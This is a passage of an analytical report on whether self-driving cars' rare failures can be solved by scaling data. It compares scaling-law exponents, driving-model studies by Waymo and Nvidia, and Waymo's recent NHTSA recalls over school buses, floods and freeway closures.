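Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it competes with companies that rely on end-to-end learning. On the same day, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, called scaling "too slow" for rare, safety-critical scenarios and presented an in-house Mobileye tool for finding failures. On 16 June, according to its *Autonomous Driving* news page, the company announced plans for its own robotaxi business. Anyone can check the algebra, but Mobileye's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the assumptions.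 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the analysis does not mean end-to-end learning can't work.

### What language models show about the exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their slow rate with evidence from language models. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. They write that under one such law, the "Chinchilla law", error falls as T to the power −α, where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. Even at α = 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

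The published Chinchilla exponent is almost three times as large. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text in training. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will write next.

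Two later fits put the data exponent even higher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the results from a published chart, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and reported a new fit of 0.366. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports 0.353 for a different collection of text.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), did report exponents below 0.1: 0.095 for data, 0.076 for model size and 0.050 for computing power. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua may have attributed these older figures to Chinchilla.

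| Fit | Data exponent | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | × 34 billion | × 10²¹ |
| Figure used by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 0.1 | × 10 billion | × 10²⁰ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | × 3,700 | × 14 million |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | × 680 | × 470,000 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | × 540 | × 290,000 |

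Much of the difference between the exponents comes from a constant that Hoffmann and colleagues included for the part of the loss that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues instead fitted a curve that falls all the way to zero. In the Chinchilla formula with a very large model, going from one billion to 10 billion pieces of text lowers the total loss from 2.93 to 2.34. Fitting a curve without a constant to those two points gives an exponent of 0.098. But the part of the loss that more data can remove almost halves, from 1.24 to 0.65. This part is the better comparison for driving errors, because a driver's unpredictable choice between two safe options is not an error.

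The larger exponents greatly shorten the time needed to collect enough data. Suppose a company has 500,000 hours of driving and a million customers' cars that each record an hour a day. At an exponent of 0.1, collecting enough data to cut error tenfold would take about 14 million years. At 0.28 it would take about five years, and at 0.366 about nine months. A hundredfold cut would still take centuries at 0.366, so relying on raw data alone remains a problem, though a smaller one than an exponent of 0.1 implies. These estimates use exponents from text, and the exponents for driving may differ.

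### Scaling laws measured on driving

The largest published study is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. Waymo trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once. The models received a map and the positions of nearby road users instead of camera images.

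The loss fell as a power law in computing power, but the curve began to flatten, and a power law plus a constant fitted the results much better. Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic, but they suspect it comes from the limited data, overlapping training examples and the simple description of each scene. They also found that the best model size grows with computing power with an exponent of 0.63, and the number of training examples with an exponent of 0.44. With ten times the computing power, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents do not measure how fast errors fall.

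They then tested the models in 30-second closed-loop simulations of scenes chosen for interest and variety. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing power increased, again towards a constant. This is good evidence that scale improves driving and not just prediction, though Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for failures. Waymo's own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less cautious. It tells developers that they "can begin to know with certainty" that better and larger data and models will improve performance, and extends the simulation result to real-world driving.

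In a side experiment, Waymo trained models only on the movements of other road users, and they could predict how Waymo's own car would move. Ten miles of watching another vehicle were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstration by a Waymo driver. This could help with rare events because a fleet can learn from how the drivers around it deal with a strange situation, although Waymo's own cars collected all the observations in this experiment.

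Nvidia, which makes chips and driving software, measured how much errors fall when only the amount of training data increases. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-based model trained on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested in areas outside the training data. The table shows how far the model's planned position was from the human driver's after three seconds. The last column shows how much data a larger network needed to match the smaller one's final result.

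| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error with 4,096 hours | Error with 8,192 hours | Change | Hours the larger network needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.903 m | 0.880 m | −2.5% | 2,970 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.793 m | 1.731 m | −3.5% | 2,597 |
| Lane changing | 3.0% | 1.583 m | 1.543 m | −2.5% | 1,815 |

In the last doubling of data, lane changing improved by the same percentage as lane keeping, and turning improved by more. The less common manoeuvres had larger errors, but the relative gap was not growing. The fitted exponents, 0.413 for lane keeping and 0.348 for lane changing, do suggest that lane changing improves more slowly. Turning needed a different formula, so its exponent isn't comparable. Lane changes and turns are also thousands of times more common than long-tail events such as a mattress on the freeway, so these results are weak evidence about such events.

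Naumann and colleagues estimate that lowering the overall error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. Their formula implies that even unlimited data would lower it by less than 7%. This limit comes from the formula's constant, which matters more here than the exponent. But a larger network, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, reached the same overall error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, so the limit was at least partly due to the smaller network's size. The larger network reduced the data needed most for lane changes, the rarest of the three manoeuvres.

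In closed-loop tests on two simulated highways with little traffic, the car drove farther before leaving the road as the training set grew to 256 hours, but the distance then levelled off at about a kilometre. Larger planning networks and altered training images did not help. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning. They do not report steady gains in closed-loop tests, although *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) says their Nvidia study found them there too.

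Waymo's and Nvidia's closed-loop results are hard to reconcile, partly because the studies differ in many ways. Waymo's models did not have to interpret simulated camera images and had several seconds of history, while Nvidia's had only the current images and the car's current motion. Zheng and colleagues also found a power law in open-loop tests and a different pattern in closed-loop ones. More recently, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that closed-loop results followed a power law in most kinds of case. The results for reversing were noisy because the test contained few such cases, but the model had no collisions in them after training on more than 5,000 scenes.

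Researchers have also begun to fit scaling laws to models that generate driving video. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses a power law plus a constant for each of model size, training and computing power.

None of these studies measures what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are worried about, because rare cases barely affect average error. If a type of scene makes up one example in a million and the model goes from always failing on it to always getting it right, the average failure rate falls by only one in a million. The scaling curve could therefore be smooth, and closed-loop failures could keep falling, even if the model made no progress on the rarest scenes.

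### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. In an interview that strangecosmos quotes, Karpathy said of self-driving that "every single nine is the same amount of work." A demonstration that works nine times in ten has reached only the first nine. He thought Tesla had gone through two or three nines in his five years there.

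Under this rule, each unit of work divides failures by ten, so failures fall exponentially with work. Under a power law, each new nine multiplies the total data needed by a fixed factor. With an exponent of 0.1, a company that got its second nine from 1,000 hours of driving would need 10¹³ hours for the third and 10²³ for the fourth. With an exponent of 0.366, it would need about 540,000 hours and then about 290 million. The two rules contradict each other if work means collecting data for an unchanged method.

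Exponential growth in data could reconcile them. A fleet that doubled its total data every year would gain a nine every 33 years with an exponent of 0.1, or every nine years with an exponent of 0.366. Both are much slower than two or three nines in five years. To gain a nine every two years from data alone, a company would have to multiply its total data every year by 100,000 with an exponent of 0.1, or by about 23 with an exponent of 0.366.

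If Karpathy's rule is even roughly right and the exponent is small, the methods must have improved too. Nvidia's larger network is a modest example, since it matched the smaller one's performance with 63% less data. Waymo describes several bigger changes. It replaced many specialised models with a few large ones, moved from replaying recordings to closed-loop simulation, and built an AI "critic" to detect bad driving on the road and in simulation. It also added a model that processes images and text, to help the car in situations "far outside its standard training data". Each change can reduce errors at any given amount of data, so a series of them could look like steady progress even if, under each method, adding data helps less and less.

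This fits the continuity view only if "the same methods" includes methods that keep changing. A supporter can reasonably say that larger networks and better simulators are ordinary engineering. But the march of nines does not support the stronger claim that a company can keep its current design unchanged and wait for more data.

The rule is weak evidence because it is one engineer's recollection, and Karpathy did not say how he measured work or failures. The number of nines also depends on the unit. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has three nines per mile, but at 30 miles an hour it has about five nines per second. Karpathy also spoke of "different pockets of behavior that need patching", which sounds more like the many-solutions view than like steady progress.

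### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman, who also calls the long tail a "heavy tail", reaches a conclusion similar to Mobileye's, but his argument doesn't depend on how neural networks learn. He compares learning about rare events to studying a lottery by recording the results of a million tickets. The sample would probably miss the grand prize, which matters more than all the small prizes.

How much a company gains from fixing the failures it finds depends on how many kinds there are and how often each occurs. Suppose two cars each fail once in 100,000 miles on average. The first has 10 kinds of failure and the second has 100,000, and within each car all kinds are equally likely. After 100 million miles, each car will have failed about 1,000 times. The first will have had each kind of failure about 100 times, so fixing them all removes the problem. The second will have had about 995 kinds, nearly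 all of them once, and fixing them all would lower its failure rate by only about 1%. Mobileye's slides for investors drew the same contrast between an optimistic scenario with a few rare events and a pessimistic one with too many for any single fix to matter.

A low failure rate does not show how hard a self-driving car's remaining failures will be to remove. Two cars can have the same safety record today but differ greatly in how much they will improve. An engineer could learn more from how often the same failures repeat.

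Koopman gives two reasons to expect something like the second car. First, ordinary things combine in unusual ways. 100 familiar elements, such as a cyclist, a stop sign or a puddle, can form 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. Second, the world keeps changing, so new rare events replace old ones. He adds that extra training on a known failure sometimes doesn't fix it, and suspects that this is a particular problem for end-to-end models.

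However, counting combinations overstates the difficulty if the right response to most of them follows from their parts. A car that can handle cyclists and puddles separately may not need extra training to handle a cyclist riding through a puddle. Zheng and colleagues report this kind of generalisation. Koopman's own example of a stop sign in a construction worker's hand shows that it can fail, because the worker changes what the sign requires. The heavy-tail argument is stronger the more combinations are like this one, but nobody has measured what share are.

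Koopman thinks the useful question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He expects this to take at least a decade, "if it can be done at all", and sees remote assistance as an essential part of how driverless services handle rare situations in the meantime. His forecast depends on what risk people will accept as well as on the mathematics. The low crash rates of today's services show that cars with remote help can already drive millions of miles between serious failures.

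### The curse of rarity

The events that matter most for safety are so uncommon that almost all driving data contain no information about them. Researchers call this the curse of rarity. It makes learning slow even if every example has one right answer and the tail of rare situations is not especially heavy.

Suppose a network trains on batches of 1,000 examples and a dangerous situation makes up one example in a million. Then 999 batches in 1,000 do not contain it. When a batch does contain it, the other 999 examples mostly train the network to improve at ordinary driving. Training therefore gives a very noisy estimate of how to improve the network's driving in the dangerous situation.

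Testing has the same problem. The relative uncertainty in a measured rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events observed, so measuring a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 events. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, that means 10 billion miles of driving with unchanged software. A developer who changes the software every few weeks cannot directly measure whether the latest version handles that event better than the previous one.

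Under the curse of rarity, the data needed grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event, so an event that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model, from Mobileye, would require a hundred times as much.

If developers find or simulate enough examples of a rare event to make it 1,000 times as common in training, the number of training examples they need falls by a factor of 1,000 under the curse of rarity and by a factor of a million in Mobileye's model. Waymo accepts that it is "impossible to find every edge case on the road" and uses simulation to test some of the rarest events before its cars meet them. But simulation helps only with events that a developer has recorded or that a person or program has generated.

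## Whether the remaining failures share a cause: the evidence of recalls

Companies seldom publish lists of the ways their cars still fail, but American law requires them to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Waymo has filed eight of these reports, known as recalls, five of them in the twelve months to November 2026. The recent recalls did not require any car to return to a workshop, because Waymo owns its fleet and sends out new software itself.

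Waymo's recalls are a skewed sample of its failures because they cover only those that got past testing and that the company judged to be safety defects. They leave out the faults that engineers fix in routine releases. But each recall report has to describe the defect and the remedy, so recalls are the best public evidence on whether the remaining failures have much in common.

### The argument for many solutions

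The many-solutions view rests on four premises:

1. The remaining failures have different causes.
2. A fix for one kind of failure does not fix the others.
3. Fixes can interfere, so that a change meant to improve one behaviour makes another worse.
4. New kinds of failure keep arriving.

If all four premises are true, a developer who repairs failures one at a time will need many separate repairs, will sometimes undo old ones and may never finish. But premises about the repairs engineers have made so far can't prove a conclusion about every method they might try. A long record of narrow fixes would make a general method look less likely without ruling it out.

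| Recall | Date of report | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses (25E-084) | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a bus was still signalling them to stop | New software by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads (26E-026) | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending in May |
| Freeway construction (26E-035) | 17 June 2026, amended 2 July | 3,871 | Entered work zones and drove through at speed | New software by 29 June 2026 |
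| Closed freeway lanes (26E-086) | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | None by 30 November; no freeway driving meanwhile |
| Police directing traffic | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | New software by 6 November 2026 |

These counts overlap because the same cars are recalled repeatedly, and the increase mostly reflects a growing fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists only 1,212 vehicles in a May 2025 recall over gates and chains. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report of 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, which is the figure from the June recall. The higher count, from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), appears to cover the whole driverless fleet.

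### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)).

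Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused this behaviour until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

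Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a fix that prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions caused by the fault. The Robot Report noted that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem, and asked the company not to operate while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo declined because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

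Waymo cars kept passing school buses, and at least one did so for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. The findings are preliminary, but the car apparently waited until a person gave it the wrong answer.

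On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's public schools six. NHTSA lists only eight citations from Austin in its summary and keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

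NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) does not connect the crash to the school bus fault, and neither agency has named a cause, so the crash is not yet evidence for or against a shared cause.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The mistake was in how the car responded, since its sensors and perception software had detected the water.

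Waymo restricted the service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This reduces the risk by shrinking the operational design domain, but it doesn't make the car better at judging water. Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it could describe one. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* states that a software patch failed to fix the flooding problem, but it gives no details, and Waymo's May report mentions no patch.

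### Freeway construction zones

In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

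Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or" it failed to recognise the construction zone. The fix would be better perception if the car missed the cones, but different priorities if it detected them and crossed them to avoid something else.

In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo only promised a remedy. By the amended version of 2 July, it had installed one on every car capable of driverless operation. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June,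 a month before public rides returned.

### The November closures and California's ban

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, and on 9 November three cars entered the Route 101 closure near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car came upon a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Rivers reports that the car tried to pass the police and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it.

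California's ban followed on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles referred to the corrective actions after the May incidents and called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The June remedy is therefore complete but was not enough, and as of 30 November Waymo had no remedy for the November recall.

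The second November recall concerns junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something blocked its view of the officer and the car was then in a collision. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall (Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026)).

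### What recurrence after a fix shows

NHTSA found that most school bus incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November 2025. Roughly 36 school weeks then passed before the query opened. If cars had kept passing buses at the same weekly rate, and all the earlier incidents fell within those nine weeks, about 80% of incidents would have come after the fix.

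| Share of incidents after the fix | Weekly rate after the fix, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 times |
| 80% | The same |
| 95% | 4.8 times |

All three shares are majorities, so "most" could describe a fix that helped a lot or one that was followed by a sharp deterioration. Because mileage was growing, the weekly rate looks worse than the rate per mile. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and at least another 171 million by the following June, an average of more than three million a week. If the fleet had doubled its weekly mileage and each car had passed buses as often as before, 89% of incidents would have come after the fix.

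The best measure would be incidents per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many encounters each car had logged (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Waymo has publicly said only that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", in a January statement quoted by Education Week (2026). If the figure were 3,000 a week, the 12 citations in seven weeks that Waymo linked to the original fault would be about one per 1,750 encounters. Some violations presumably went unnoticed, so the true rate was probably higher.

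Recurrence shows that the remedy did not remove the behaviour, but the original fault may still have been fixed. In the January incident in Austin, a remote worker's mistake produced the same violation, which could have happened even if Waymo had completely repaired the conflict over priority vehicles. A regulator can reasonably treat both as one problem because the danger to the children is the same, but an engineer has to treat them separately because their causes differ.

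The evidence against the freeway remedy is stronger. Waymo listed 13 entries into construction zones over 38 days in April and May, and 11 incidents in closed lanes over 40 days in October and November. The comparison is crude because Waymo said it had also considered "other events" in the spring, and it has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But a remedy that worked well should have reduced the count by much more unless freeway driving grew enormously.

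The count of incidents also overstates the number of separate failures. Five of the six Phoenix entries took place on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and three cars entered the Burlingame closure in November. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. This makes a shared fault more dangerous than one driver's lapse, but the 13 incidents may involve only three or four kinds of error.

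Few of the failures hurt anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school bus fault or the November lane closures, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers do. But 11 closed-lane incidents without a collision are too few to show that the next one will be harmless. Even if each incident independently had a 24% chance of causing a collision, all 11 would pass without one about one time in 20. A low rate of harm also has little bearing on whether the failures have a common remedy.

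### Separate causes and narrow fixes

The first premise holds for the causes that Waymo and the NTSB have described. A conflict between two features caused cars to pass school buses in autumn 2025, and a remote worker's wrong answer had the same result in January. The car in San Antonio responded too weakly to water it had detected. Waymo could not attribute all of the freeway failures to either poor recognition or bad priorities. The collision at the police-controlled junction happened after a car lost sight of the officer.

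However, sorting failures by scene can hide both differences and similarities in their causes. An Austin-style failure can happen because the car abandons its stop by itself or because it follows bad advice, and the two look the same from the street. School buses and freeway work zones are very different scenes, but in both cases the software prioritised a reasonable aim over a more important one.

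There is also good evidence for the second premise. The November 2025 fix changed which aim the car prioritised at a stopped school bus, but six months later a car still prioritised the wrong aim at a line of cones. The June 2026 remedy improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". In November, a car on an open freeway tried to get past the highway patrol. The June improvement might have prevented this if it had applied wherever police control traffic.

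But recalls encourage narrow fixes. A company with a dangerous fault on the road wants the smallest change that will remove it, because a small change is quicker to test and less likely to cause unexpected problems. Waymo made its school bus fix outside the normal release schedule for this reason or a similar one. With a year instead of a few weeks, engineers might have chosen a broader remedy, such as retraining the whole planner on scenes in which someone directs traffic. The narrow fixes are therefore better evidence of how companies handle urgent defects than of whether broader fixes are possible.

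Waymo followed much the same process for each fix. Its staff noticed incidents, a safety committee reviewed them, the company restricted the service or changed the software, and a safety board decided on a recall. Waymo already has a general solution in the weakest sense, a single procedure for finding and fixing failures, but that procedure led to a different software change each time.

### Conflicts between rules

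The school bus recall is the clearest public example of changes interfering with each other. The features for giving way to buses and the rule about stopping for them both had a sensible purpose, but they conflicted once Waymo changed a third part of the system, the method of prediction. Engineers who tested each part separately might have found nothing wrong.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of features. A system with 20 features has 190 pairs that could conflict, and one with 40 has 780. Most pairs will never conflict. For example, a rule about railway crossings is unlikely to clash with one about parking. But the school bus fault depended on a third component, and there are 9,880 ways to choose three features from 40, which is too many to test each one in every kind of scene.

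The freeway recall involved a simpler conflict. Many planners assign a penalty to each undesirable outcome and choose the path with the lowest total. Waymo has not published its penalties, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the penalty is 5 for crossing a line of cones and 8 for passing too close to a swerving truck. A car beside the truck will cross the cones and enter the work zone, as the cars in the Bay Area may have done. Raising the penalty for crossing the cones to 10 keeps the car in its lane.

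If the closed lane is empty and the truck is about to hit the car, the car should cross the cones, but the new cost will prevent it. The planner could raise the cost of the truck as it gets closer and lower the cost of the cones when no workers are present. Each refinement requires more information about the scene. In the domain adaptation bound, λ is large for planners with fixed costs, because no single pair of costs is right both for an occupied work zone and for an empty lane beside an out-of-control truck. λ could be small for planners whose costs depend on the scene.

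Waymo's June remedy raised the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards. There is no public evidence that this caused new failures, and the November incidents look like the old problem continuing. So the record contains one documented case of interference and one remedy that carried an obvious risk of it. This shows that fixes can interfere, but not how often they do. An end-to-end model has no separately written rules that could conflict, but retraining it on one kind of scene can still change how it behaves in others.

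### Whether new kinds of failure keep arriving

According to The Next Web, Waymo's first three recalls concerned a towed truck, telephone poles, and gates and chains. The next five concerned school buses, floods, freeway construction, closed freeway lanes and police officers. Closed freeway lanes are similar to freeway construction, so the eight recalls cover about seven kinds of failure. This seems more likely if many kinds of failure remain than if only a few do.

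The rate per mile has hardly changed, though. Waymo had three recalls in its first 100 million miles and has had five since, over at least 171 million more, which is less than 3 per 100 million. Eight recalls are too few to establish a trend, and the threshold for filing one may have changed. But if developers were quickly running out of new failures to find, the rate should have dropped by now.

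People who hold the continuity view can attribute the recalls to Waymo's continued expansion into harder places. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025 and in San Antonio in February 2026, and within months it had recalls over freeway work zones and a San Antonio flood. New failures are to be expected when a company enters a new domain, and they might become rare once it stops expanding. The school bus recall fits this explanation less well, because a software change caused the problem on streets where Waymo was already driving.

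The failures also occur in fairly common situations. The Next Web objects that highway construction is "a daily feature of American freeways", and school buses run every school day. Mobileye's argument about scenes that appear once in a million examples does not easily explain why a fleet that meets thousands of school buses a week has trouble with them. In September 2025, Waymo needed a test that would have revealed the conflict before the release, rather than more data about stopped buses.

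### One weakness behind several recalls

Several of these failures may all occur because the software does not understand what a scene means or who has authority in it. A person who understood those things would not need a separate rule for each case.

| Case | What the car had detected | What a competent driver would understand |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | The bus, for which it was stopping or had stopped | The order to stop lasts until the bus withdraws it |
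| Freeway closure | Unclear; it may have missed the work zone | The crew controls everything behind the cones |
| Officer at a junction | The officer's directions | An order still applies when a truck hides the officer |
| Traffic break | Not public | The police are holding back every lane, including the shoulder |
| Flood | Water that might be too deep | Driving slowly does not make deep water safe |

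In the first four cases, someone outside the car had the authority to decide when or where traffic could move. Koopman's example of a stop sign in a construction worker's hand belongs with them, since the worker decides when cars may go. A single model that tracked who was directing traffic, over what area and until when might avoid all of these mistakes. Proponents of giving cars a model that can reason about unfamiliar scenes hope it will do this.

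The flood fits this reading less well. In Waymo's account, nobody had closed the road, and the driver had to judge the water's depth and decide that a detour was better than the risk of driving through. Telephone poles, gates and chains have even less to do with authority. So even if this reading is right, the common weakness accounts for perhaps four or five of the eight recalls.

A looser description of the cause would cover more of the failures, but one as loose as "poor judgement" would cover any failure and so wouldn't be useful. To be an explanation, a shared weakness has to imply that a remedy aimed at some of the failures will also reduce the others. For example, training a model on police officers and roadworks should make it better at stopping for school buses, without extra examples of buses. Waymo has reported no experiment of this kind, and its school bus and freeway remedies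 mostly targeted the recalled defects.

The January incident suggests that understanding alone is not enough. The remote worker had a person's general knowledge of school buses and still answered a yes-or-no question wrongly. The NTSB has not explained why. A poor camera view or a rushed reading would point to the design of the assistance system, and a better driving model would then help only by asking fewer questions. The five human drivers who passed the same bus presumably also knew what its flashing lights meant.

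## Methods meant to cover all remaining cases at once

Edwin Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, thinks that trying to list every edge case before a car meets it is a losing strategy, because new ones keep appearing. He told Tech Brew that it is "the game of Pokemon", in which players try to collect every creature. A 16-year-old fresh out of driver's education has seen very little, yet can reason through a situation that the class didn't cover. Olson thinks that general-purpose vision software already copes fairly well with strange objects, such as a pedestrian's disco ball. Human behaviour is harder, and he argues that a car that could reason about it would need far less data than the "hundreds of millions of miles" that rote learning takes.

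If Olson is right, the remaining cases have a general solution and the many-solutions view is wrong. He has a commercial interest in the argument, since it implies that a company can catch up without an enormous fleet. His comparison also leaves out the 16 years the teenager has spent learning how water, fire, animals and police officers behave before the first driving lesson. A car needs that knowledge too, and developers are trying to supply it with text and pictures from the internet, practice in simulation, and generated video.

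The separate-problem view predicts that hard domains need new methods, so it matters whether the methods in this section are new. The old approach is imitation learning, and using a bigger network with more recordings doesn't make it new. A method counts as new here if it teaches the network something about driving that more recordings of the same kind would not. The best evidence is an experiment that keeps the recordings the same and changes only what the network learns from.

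### Reasoning in words before planning

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and outputs text and a driving plan. Developers build it from a model already trained on a vast collection of pictures and text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) illustrates the appeal with the example of a burning vehicle. The lane past it may be clear, so a planner that checks only for free space would drive by the flames. A model with general knowledge of fires can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

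The car in this example can already turn round, and it needs general knowledge only to choose that manoeuvre over the others it can perform. An entirely new scene may therefore require no new driving skill, which makes the argument more plausible than it first sounds. The argument would also apply to many of the situations behind Waymo's recalls, in which the right response was usually to stop or stay put.

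Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model in detail. It works in three steps:

1. The model receives images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, such as slowing for a stop sign and yielding to a car that is already crossing.
3. A separate decoder uses the images, the motion and the explanation to produce a path for the next six seconds.

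Nvidia used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and added explanations, many of them machine-written, to 700,000 clips. To test whether the explanations helped, it trained otherwise similar models to produce different outputs. The table shows the average distance over six seconds between the human driver's path and the closest of six proposed paths.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
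|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Named manoeuvres and path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation and path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Explanations cut the error by 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in challenging ones. This fits Olson's argument, which implies a larger benefit in hard scenes. But about half of the improvement in challenging scenes came from naming the manoeuvre without giving a reason for it. Nvidia also kept the test regions out of training, but not whole kinds of event, so the result applies more to rare scenes than to unprecedented ones.

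Nvidia then ran closed-loop tests on 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving. The share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. The share with close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene. If close encounters are counted only when the car was at fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. The gain was modest, the test was small, and the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

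### Does the reasoning steer the car?

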